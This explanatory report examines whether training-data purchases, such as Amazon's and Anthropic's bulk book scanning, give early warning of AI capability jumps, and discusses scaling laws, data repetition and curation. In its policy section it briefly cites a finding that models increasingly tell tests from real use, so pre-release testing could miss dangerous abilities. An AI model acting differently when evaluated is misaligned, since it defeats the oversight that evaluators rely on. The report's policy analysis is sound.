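# Large-Scale Data Acquisition as an Early Warning of AI Capability

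## What it would mean for data acquisition to give early warning

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. The companies that build them need trillions of words, along with code, images and examples of skilled work. They copy pages from the web, scan printed books, license newspapers and forums, buy private archives and pay specialists to write new material. Most of this happens out of sight, but some of it leaves traces that outsiders can find, called acquisition signals. Examples include a contract, a court filing, a bankruptcy sale, or visits from a crawler (a program that moves between web pages and copies them). If such signals reliably came before advances in AI, governments and researchers could watch them and gain months to prepare.

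In July 2026 an anonymous customer ordered around 1,000 books through Biblio, an online marketplace. The bookseller agreed to hide an Apple AirTag in one of them, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026), and reporters followed the parcel to Las Vegas. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* revealed that Amazon cuts the bindings off books there and scans the pages as AI training data, destroying the books in the process. In 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, an anonymous worker put the number of scanners at 20 to 25 and reported handling books of every kind, including library discards, papers once presented to the British Parliament and whole pallets in Japanese. Outsiders now know that Amazon is buying books in bulk. The question for early warning is what new capabilities they should expect in Amazon's models as a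 result, and when.

### From a purchase to an ability

Getting from the parcel to an answer takes several steps, any of which can fail. Amazon has to turn the paper into a usable dataset and train a model on it. The model has to gain a new ability, and somebody has to measure that ability.

Turning paper into a dataset takes scanning, character recognition and curation, which means selecting, cleaning and mixing data already in hand. The dataset can appear years after scanning begins and hold fewer books than the original collection. Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006. When Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) retrieved the scans for *Institutional Books 1.0*, Google's list held 1,075,899 volumes, of which about 71,000 had no scanned pages. The rest contained roughly 248 billion tokens, the units of text a language model reads, each about three quarters of an English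 word. Models divide text differently, and another model's method gave 311 billion for the same pages. In 2025, 19 years after scanning began, the team released the 983,004 volumes it had identified as free of copyright, some 242 billion tokens. Google had held the scans throughout. A company with a product in mind will presumably move faster, and it may also discard more. By the Amazon worker's account, staff check barcodes on arrival to weed out duplicates, and an outsider who counts pallets cannot see how many books they reject.

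Training then happens in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of general data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then uses smaller, targeted data or tasks to shape what the model does well, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. The computation used in training is called compute and is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers.

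How an observer should interpret a purchase depends heavily on which stage of training it is for. At the Harvard average of about 231,000 tokens a volume, the Biblio order would yield some 230 million tokens. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta said it had trained one of its models on more than 30 trillion. The order would make up less than one part in 100,000 of that training data, and the whole Harvard release less than 1 per cent. A purchase therefore has to be enormous to matter in pretraining by volume alone. Post-training can use far less data. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with a stronger model. Observers watching warehouses would see no trace of a file that small. Outsiders also cannot simply ask which stage a dataset went into, or whether the developer used it at all, since most leading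 AI firms have refused to disclose details of their training data, as ODI, a British institute that works on data policy, has pointed out.

A model trained on all the new books may show no noticeable improvement. Scaling laws describe a regular relation between the amount of data and a model's average error, but Howe (2026) observes in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that a particular ability can appear abruptly while the average improves smoothly. It is just as easy to credit new data with gains that have other causes. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A developer could scan a million books, overhaul its post-training in the same year, and release a much better model, with little of the improvement coming from the books.

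### What counts as a jump

Almost every new model is better than its predecessor at something, so an observer who looks for improvement after a data purchase will find it, whatever the purchase was. A capability jump is a rise in measured performance in some domain that is clearly above the earlier trend. To test the claim that a purchase gives early warning of a jump, the observer has to specify beforehand one or more benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule), the trend over a stated earlier period, and how far above that trend performance must rise to count.

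Cybersecurity provides a measured example from 2026. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in hacking skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index and comparing the model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own test, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier models, in a field where performance was already rising fast.

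Whether that makes one jump or two depends on the threshold. Both models jumped if we count any departure whose interval excludes zero, but only Mythos Preview did if the departure must be at least six months. I would accept either threshold, but only if the observer wrote it down before learning which company had bought what.

The domain also needs to be defined carefully. Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well a model builds an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence there is less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase may partly reflect spending. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor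 flaw and raised four false positives. Epoch AI can support the claim that Mythos Preview was a jump in exploit development, but the claim that it was a jump in cybersecurity is too vague to score.

### Lag and warning time

Lag is the time from the start of a data acquisition to the release of a system whose ability depends on it. Warning time is the time from when outsiders could first know of the acquisition to that release. People who discuss data purchases as a leading indicator tend to confuse the two. Even a long lag gives outsiders no warning if they can't learn of the acquisition until the release, and warning time is negative if they can only learn of it afterward.

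The Bodleian Libraries at Oxford illustrate the difference. According to their *Digitisation and AI*, they began a pilot project on large-scale digitisation in February 2025 with money from OpenAI. The libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education* announced the work on 4 March, saying it would make material searchable for students and researchers, including 3,500 dissertations from 1498 to 1884. The public learned only in September 2026 that the scans had gone into OpenAI's training set. The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, attributes this to internal documents and notes that the original announcement did not explicitly mention training. Oxford disputes that it hid anything and calls the material modest in scale.

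Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had released a model that depended on these scans in January 2026. The lag would be eleven months. An observer who took the March 2025 announcement as a signal would have had ten months' warning, but would have been guessing at the purpose of the scans. An observer who waited for proof that the scans had reached a training set would have got it eight months after the release.

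A signal can also track its target almost perfectly and still come too late. Howe, an independent researcher, trained 30 very small language models that differed only in their random starting point, and looked for early signs of one simple skill: continuing a sequence that the model has seen before. One sign was the formation of an internal component that the skill builds on, and another was a fall in the model's overall error. Both predicted the order in which the 30 models would gain the skill, with the same correlation of 0.977. But the internal component gave a median of 975 training steps' notice, while the fall in error gave only 50, by which time the skill was already emerging. These are toy models, and people outside a company could not observe such internal signs. Still, a correlation between data purchases and capability advances similarly can't show whether the purchases give early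 warning unless someone has dated both the advances and the news of the purchases.

### Hits, false alarms and misses

A hit is a signal followed by a jump, a false alarm is a signal with no jump after it, and a miss is a jump with no signal before it. The base rate is how often jumps occur in a given period, whether or not there was a signal. An invented example shows why all four are needed. An observer follows 40 developers for a year. In January, 12 of them visibly buy large archives. By December, 10 of the 40 have released a model that meets the agreed definition of a jump.

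| | Jump by December | No jump |
|---|---|---|
| Visible purchase in January | 4 (hits) | 8 (false alarms) |
| No visible purchase | 6 (misses) | 22 |

The rate of jumps is 4 in 12, or 33 per cent, after a purchase, compared with a base rate of 10 in 40, or 25 per cent. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance, so a journalist could write a persuasive article about the four hits without showing that purchases predict jumps. If all 40 developers bought archives in January, purchases would precede all ten jumps and there would be no misses, but the signal would be worthless because it would not separate the developers that will advance from those that will not. Something like this may already be true of the largest companies, if all of them buy data all the time.

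Nobody reports on the 22 developers that bought no data and gained no new capability, but the base rate can't be calculated without them. Howe applies a similar test to forecasts based on a model's internal components, using training runs in which the skill could not develop to check for false alarms. There were none in the first ten runs. Howe then designed a training language in which the internal component was useful for a different reason, and the alarm went off in all ten runs even though the skill was still blocked.

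Companies, too, buy books for more than one reason. In *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, Sataua (2026) describes several cases in which the purpose is unclear. A firm named 2077AI sent Dutch antiquarian dealers a list of 3,001 titles to price for shipment to China. At least one dealer took it for spam, and the firm did not answer questions about AI. ISBNdb, a book metadata company, advertised bulk purchasing for AI laboratories, then said it had never launched the service. Zoom Books, which German and Swiss reports linked to unusual orders, says it recycles and trades books. Counting all three as signals risks false alarms, because the purchases may have had nothing to do with AI.

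### Which developer, which domain, by what date

"Data acquisition predicts capability" could mean that it shows which developer will advance, in which domain, or by what date. The evidence may well support only one of these claims.

The Amazon shipment identifies a developer but hardly points to a domain. Booksellers suspect that the buyers are working through the list of ISBNs, the serial numbers of published books, because the very large orders never included rare books without one, according to a passage of 404 Media's report that FlowingData reproduces. Trying to buy every book would not reveal a particular plan. The 2077AI titles were mostly academic works from 2020 and 2021, which narrows the subject a little, though the list still ran from business to medicine. Outsiders don't know which model the titles were for, if any.

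Identifying the developer is also less of an achievement than it looks, because companies that can afford millions of books can afford chips and researchers too, and would probably have advanced anyway. Knowing the domain is more useful, since the same developer need not lead in every domain. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics, with a record score, but behind it in software engineering. A purchase shows at most when work on a new capability begins. The release date depends on how fast the company processes the material, when its next training run begins and when it chooses to release the result, and someone tracking book purchases can see none of these.

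### Why anyone wants such a signal

People usually learn what a model can do by testing it, which is possible only once the model exists. That may be too late for governments' purposes. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could restrain advanced AI, argues that states need to know before anyone has developed a catastrophically dangerous system, and adds that benchmarks often fail to capture important abilities. Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability.

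Compute gives earlier notice than data and is easier to count, which is why much oversight rests on it. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the same survey by Inside Privacy, a legal blog. Epoch AI estimates compute for many models whose developers publish no figure, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* shows. But a compute total doesn't show whether a model was trained on novels or exploit code. It can also mislead about how capable a model is. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The attraction of watching data is that, unlike compute, it bears on what a model is learning.

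*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that decision-makers track indicators of AI progress but warns against treating them as trip wires that set off an automatic response. A bulk order of second-hand books is an ambiguous signal, so officials should probably respond by asking the buyer what the books are for.

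## How data turns into capability

The same million books can help one developer a lot and another very little, depending on how much text each already has and how large a model each can afford to train. Researchers estimate the difference with scaling laws that account for both factors.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens each. The models ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The team then fitted a formula to the results, which researchers now call the Chinchilla law after the model that the team built to test it:

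L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the preceding text does not always determine the next token. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

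Those constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The DeepMind team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. The old constants imply that the best ratio for a given amount of compute is about 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla. An observer who relied on the old constants would therefore expect developers to look for more than three times as much text for a model of a given size.

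Take a model with 70 billion parameters and train it first on 1 trillion tokens, then on 10 trillion. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C = 6ND. With the corrected constants the formula gives:

| | 1 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Penalty for model size | 0.0815 | 0.0815 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.0850 | 0.0366 |
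| Loss | 1.9837 | 1.9353 |
| Compute | 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

Increasing the training text from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens, with ten times the compute, lowers the loss by 0.048, or 2.4 per cent. The model's average uncertainty falls from the equivalent of choosing among 7.3 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.9. The second figure is uncertain because the largest runs behind the formula used a twentieth as much text, and because the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published would make the fall in loss 0.085.

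As the dataset grows, additional data lowers the loss by less. Going from 10 trillion to 20 trillion tokens would lower it by another 0.008, and even unlimited new text would lower it by at most 0.037 from its level at 10 trillion. If the developer added the 242 billion tokens of the Harvard release to the 10 trillion, and the books were no better or worse than the rest of the text, the loss would fall by about 0.0003. An observer who had noticed the acquisition would have little chance of detecting its effect in the finished model's loss.

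An observer who knows a developer's compute also cannot work out how much text the developer needs. The 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP in the second column could instead train a model of 187 billion parameters on 3.7 trillion tokens, with a slightly lower predicted loss of 1.928. Developers often prefer to train the smaller model on more text because it costs less to run. Two companies with the same compute might therefore need amounts of data that differ almost threefold.

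Chinchilla shows that a developer can train on far more text without acquiring more. Before 2022, most large models had trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, a DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, trained with about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Both models drew on the same in-house collection, MassiveText, and Chinchilla's training used only about three quarters of its books, a fifth of its news and an eighth of its code. DeepMind already had the text, and in 2022 it revised its calculation of how much to use.

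### Why a lower loss does not show which abilities appear

A fall of 0.048 in the loss could mean that a model has become slightly better at everything or that it has learned something new and dangerous. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in a small part of the text barely affects it. If chemistry made up a thousandth of the test text and the model's loss on chemistry dropped from 2 to 1, an enormous improvement, the overall loss would fall by only 0.001.

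Even when researchers test an ability directly, it often does not improve in step with the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in method also changed the results. Commonsense QA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, produced an irregular curve in one laboratory's set-up and a smooth one in another's, where details such as the number of answer choices differed.

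Lourie and colleagues also compared models trained on two public collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better for a given loss when the loss was measured on web pages, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on computer code. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a developer's published loss unless they know which text it was measured on.

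*LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that, among the choices a developer controls, pretraining data has the largest effect on how loss translates into test performance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on the same finding: two models with equal loss can do the same things, whatever their size or design, provided that they learned from the same data. The data determines the curve that relates loss to abilities, and a model's loss determines its position on that curve. This makes it harder to forecast capability from data acquisitions. The Chinchilla law can estimate the effect of adding more of the same text, but a developer that buys an archive of chemistry journals or court records usually wants something its present text lacks, and training on that new material moves the model to a different curve.

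### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla law also treats every token as new to the model. In practice, developers train on their best text several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Chinchilla, for example, trained on Wikipedia for 3.4 epochs.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition costs by training more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of an identical model that had read 178 billion different tokens once. To account for this they replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data:

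D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how fast repetition loses its value. R* was estimated at about 15. At that value, four passes over a dataset (R = 3) are equivalent to one pass over a dataset 3.7 times as large, and 16 passes to one 10.5 times as large. This multiple never exceeds 16, regardless of the number of passes.

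In this formula, repeating data eventually stops helping but never does harm. Real models can overfit, which means that they start to memorise their training text and predict new text less well. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, since larger models overfit sooner. The researchers then trained the models recommended by each of the competing formulas. For 250 million unique tokens and 5 × 10^18 FLOP, the Chinchilla law recommended 280 million parameters and 12 passes, while their own law recommended 700 million parameters and 5 passes. The second model predicted new text better, with uncertainty equivalent to a choice among 22.9 equally likely tokens, compared with 25.3 for the first.

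Chai and Xiong (2026) give the most detailed estimates in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They found that a token in a second pass is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens drop to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300 tokens per parameter. For a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Still, the three groups agree that text loses very little value in the first few repeats.

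A developer with 2.5 trillion tokens of good text can train a model on 10 trillion tokens by going through the text four times. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, this is about as useful as training on 9.3 trillion tokens of unrepeated text. The developer can therefore quadruple its training compute without a data purchase that outsiders could notice. This matters more as training compute outgrows the supply of good text, which Lovelace and colleagues say is already happening.

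Training repeatedly on the same text helps least when the original supply is tiny, so a modest purchase could make a visible difference in languages with little text. Muennighoff and colleagues took 100 million tokens as a realistic order of magnitude for the filtered web text available in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. An order the size of the Biblio order, 230 million tokens, could triple the supply in Basque, though it is negligible in English. The language or subject of a shipment is therefore probably more informative to an observer than its weight.

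### Yearly recipes crossed with yearly corpora

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, and J. Han published an experiment that tried to measure how much data has contributed to the progress of recent years. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one publicly documented way of building and training a model (a "recipe") and one public collection of text (a "corpus"). The recipes ran from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Between the two, researchers had changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts parameters during training), the way a model represents word order, and many smaller components. The first corpus, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages improve a model.

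Patel and Han trained models from scratch on all 49 combinations of the seven recipes and seven corpora, at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Every model used the same tokenizer and context length. At each budget they varied model size to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens. They could not compare the models by loss because the training text differed, so they used OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. For each recipe and corpus, they measured how much less compute it took to match the score of the 2019 version.

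At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvement in data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of improvement in recipes the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7, so data contributed about 3.2 times as much. To test whether the new recipes worked only with the new data, the researchers trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus once at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and modelled each score as the sum of a contribution from the recipe and one from the corpus. This accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The remaining 12 per cent came from interactions between recipe and corpus and from noise.

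The gains from the newer recipe and the newer corpus are largely separate in the scores, but they overlap a good deal in compute. If they were fully independent, a developer who adopted both the 2025 recipe and the 2025 corpus would save a factor of 44 in compute (12.0 × 3.7). Patel and Han measured the joint improvement directly at 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the two headline figures therefore overstates progress almost threefold.

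The small scale is the most serious limitation. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters, and the largest runs of 2025 used some ten million times as much compute. A small model has little capacity, so filtering out poor text may help it more than it would help a large one. Large models also need so much text that strict filtering could require training on what remains dozens of times. Much of the work on recipes went into keeping very large training runs stable and affordable, and a small experiment does not measure that benefit. Patel and Han acknowledge these limitations and add that they could tune each recipe only to a limited extent.

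The results also depend on the tests. Models tend to do better on easy multiple-choice questions in ordinary English when their training text resembles those questions, so a filter that selects pages for their effect on such scores has an advantage. Corpora could rank quite differently on programming or hard problem-solving. The experiment also left out synthetic data, material written by paid experts, and all post-training, on which developers now spend heavily. The figure of 12.0 is therefore an estimate for selected public web text and little else.

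### Better selection from the same crawl

For early warning, the size of the data gain matters less than where it came from. Most of the corpora in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that anyone can download. Their makers improved them mainly through curation, which needs no seller, contract or delivery. They extracted text more cleanly, removed duplicates and chose better pages.

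The newer corpora were also far bigger, but the extra volume can hardly have helped in this experiment, because the largest runs, at 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText already held 9 billion. Collection still played some part, since a larger scrape gives curators more pages to choose from. But the models in 2019 lacked good text rather than text in general, and the improvement came from people who learned how to find it.

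One of the seven corpora would have misled an observer tracking data acquisitions at the time. The Pile combined 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, parliamentary proceedings and computer code. The observer would have marked it as a major event and presumably expected more from it than from OpenWebText, which was built from Reddit links, but the Pile did much worse in the experiment. Patents probably do little for a model's score on everyday English questions, and Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake the smaller corpora at larger scales. On these tests, though, the observer would have raised a false alarm over the Pile and then missed the improvement when better-filtered web text later raised the scores.

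The effect of curation persists in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of model design, cites runs in which the chip company Nvidia trained three models of 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Each run used nearly 5,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. Nvidia deliberately varied only the corpus, using three curated versions of Common Crawl. The models' average scores on ten tests were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. This 7-point spread is larger than the gain from the new component the study introduces, so the study held the data fixed in its own comparisons.

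Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, the best of the three, included pages that a model had rewritten in varied forms. *Physics of Language Models* suggests that this rewriting is one likely reason for its lead. In earlier work by the same group, a model often could not answer a question about a fact after training on 100 identical statements of it, but could after training on several different phrasings. If rewriting does explain the lead, Nvidia got more knowledge out of pages that every competitor could also download. The group proposed the technique, so it has an interest in this explanation.

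Outsiders can see this sort of progress only when the curators publish their corpus, as the makers of all the collections above did. They can then train one small model on the new corpus and another on the old one and compare the two, which is a better test than counting tokens. A university department could match Patel and Han's budgets. Outsiders can't run a comparable test when a company keeps its filters private. The first outward sign of a better filter may then be the finished model, which leaves no warning time.

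### Data or algorithms

The experiment bears on an older dispute about why developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed had fallen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Forecasters usually call this algorithmic progress, a name that implies it all came from better methods.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading, because most of what forecasters count under it is progress in data. Millidge points out that Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that developers test. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained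 Qwen3 on large amounts of mathematics, code and test-like questions, much of it synthetic. Millidge also notes that laboratories pay specialists large sums for questions and worked answers.

Millidge argues from experience in the field and offers no measurements. The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 is also confounded, because the newer model was trained on more text as well as better text. Patel and Han's result supports the general claim, though for a narrower kind of data than Millidge has in mind. If Millidge is right, data deserves close attention, but the purchases to watch are those of material aimed at particular tasks, not bulk purchases. An order for a thousand worked solutions in organic chemistry would then be a stronger signal than a bulk order of novels, and would also indicate the domain of the capability.

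Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, defend a rival account. They removed modern components from a small model one at a time and measured how much compute each had saved. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They then compared the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time and was standard before 2017, with its replacement, the Transformer, which lets a model relate all the words in a passage at once. They tested both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, reaching a factor of 352 when extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023. Rebalancing models towards more data, as the Chinchilla law recommends, added a factor of 3.7. The gains they could reconstruct total 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of that on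 a logarithmic scale.

On this view, much of what looks like a stream of innovations is one old invention whose benefit grows as companies buy more chips. Data plays a small part in this account. Its total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection and other omitted improvements might explain some of the gap. They note that most historical web corpora differ by no more than a factor of three in efficiency, although the makers of one, DCLM, claim a factor of ten. An observer who accepted this account would track compute and treat data purchases mainly as evidence that a developer was preparing a larger training run.

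There are two reasons for caution. First, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, and they measured progress by loss, which is a poor way to detect better data. A corpus selected to teach reasoning may raise test scores without changing the loss on general web text. Second, the factor of 352 comes from very small models. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, notes that the argument extrapolates from results below 10^18 FLOP across about five orders of magnitude.

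The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their experiment leaves out the switch to Transformers, the largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' account. For the years after that switch, the findings agree fairly well that improvements in the basic recipe were worth less than a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that reviews the dispute, reaches a similar figure. Its example is nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a group of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a roughly 600-fold saving. The essay's writer guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, learning methods for 5, technical optimisation for 2.5 and better data for 8. The writer claims no expertise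 and chose the factors to multiply to the right total, so they show only that a large role for data is plausible.

Ho accepts both explanations but finds neither fully convincing. Ho's best guess is that software improvements of all kinds, including data and post-training, cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. Ho thinks better data is the likelier reason that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, because an invention that helps only at scale cannot easily explain that. If Ho is right, neither a count of chips nor a list of data purchases would be enough for an observer to predict capability, and the range is too wide to say how much of a new model's improvement each had predicted.

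The importance of data may also depend on the developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides gains in test scores among training scale, progress shared across the field, and company-specific advantages, which would presumably include private data and filters. At the frontier, scale alone accounts for more than the entire observed increase. In one comparison of small models, however, the training compute used to reach roughly the same score fell about fiftyfold, with shared progress and company-specific advantages contributing about equally. A company with few chips but unusually good data might therefore approach an ability that the leaders had reached through scale, and an observer who tracked only the largest buyers of chips and books would miss that company.

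## Digitization projects: books, voices and scientific archives

A company that digitises millions of printed books needs sellers, lorries, scanners and staff, so digitisation is harder to hide than most ways of acquiring data. Digitisation also has the longest record. Google began scanning whole libraries in 2004, so researchers can compare the early signs with what followed.

### From paper and speech to training text

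The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic turned printed books into training data. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the order in a copyright suit that three authors had brought against the company. Anthropic's contractors cut off the books' bindings, trimmed and scanned the pages, and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with page images and machine-readable text. Engineers then browsed the collection by language, subject and author, and copied the books they thought best for training. They removed headers, footers and page numbers, could delete duplicate copies, and converted the remaining text into tokens.

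The machine-readable text comes from optical character recognition (OCR), software that identifies letters in an image. Even if the software gets 99 per cent of characters right, about one five-letter word in 20 contains a mistake. Old typefaces, tables and formulas cause more errors than plain modern print, so a scanned chemistry journal may lose its equations. In 2008 the computer scientist Luis von Ahn and colleagues tested standard OCR on old New York Times articles and found that it got 83.5 per cent of words right. Their system, reCAPTCHA, reached 99 per cent by having people type the difficult words to get into a website. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and used it on its book scans.

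Digitizing books costs less than one might expect. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year on buying and cutting up millions of books, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by Price (2026). These figures are inexact but suggest a cost of about ten dollars a book. At that price, and at the Harvard average of 231,000 tokens a volume, two million books would cost about $20 million and yield some 460 billion tokens, or about 1.5 per cent of the 30 trillion that Meta used for one model. Ordinary paperbacks are probably shorter than Harvard's library volumes, so the real yield may be lower.

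Recording speech yields far less text for the effort than scanning books. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, or 12,000 tokens an hour, so an average Harvard volume holds as much text as 19 hours of talk. Developers who record speech mostly want audio matched to the speaker's words, because software needs such pairs to learn to recognise speech. Somebody has to transcribe at least part of the recordings, and a transcript loses tone and hesitation.

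### Google Books and the remark of 2005

Google presented its book search at the Frankfurt Book Fair in October 2004. That December it announced that it would scan books from the New York Public Library and the libraries of Harvard, Stanford, Michigan and Oxford. Google said the purpose was to let people search inside books.

A year later the historian George Dyson gave a talk at Google. *Turing's Cathedral* (Dyson, 2005) reports that one of his hosts explained afterwards that Google was not scanning the books for people: "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." Dyson did not name the host, and nobody knows whether the remark was a plan, a hope or a joke. The essay also lists possible signs that a true AI exists, including "an unquenchable thirst for raw information", but Dyson called the idea untestable for the time being.

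Someone who took the host at their word in 2005 could reasonably have forecast better search and perhaps better translation, but not when they would arrive. No method known at the time could produce a generally capable AI from a library of books. Language models mostly counted short sequences of words, and Google's researchers did not publish the Transformer until 2017. Google did make a notable advance in machine translation in 2005 by using far more text, but that text came from the web.

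The copyright litigation kept the scans in the news for a decade but added little to that forecast. The Authors Guild sued in September 2005, and a group of publishers followed in October. In 2008 the parties proposed a settlement that would have let researchers run computer analysis on the scanned books, including research on automated translation, so readers of the proposal could see that the scans had uses beyond search. A judge rejected the settlement in 2011. Google won in the trial court in 2013 and on appeal in 2015, by which time it had scanned more than 20 million books. The appeal judges held that Google could lawfully copy whole books to provide search and short extracts, but they did not rule on training language models.

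That question reached a court in July 2026, when the publishers Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google in New York. Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Google trained its Gemini models and their predecessors on works from Google Books, Google Play Books (its ebook shop) and Google Scholar (its search engine for academic articles). It quotes Gemini's lead engineer as saying "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess". It also quotes a Google finding that training only on public-domain books lowered performance on several benchmarks, but gives no figures.

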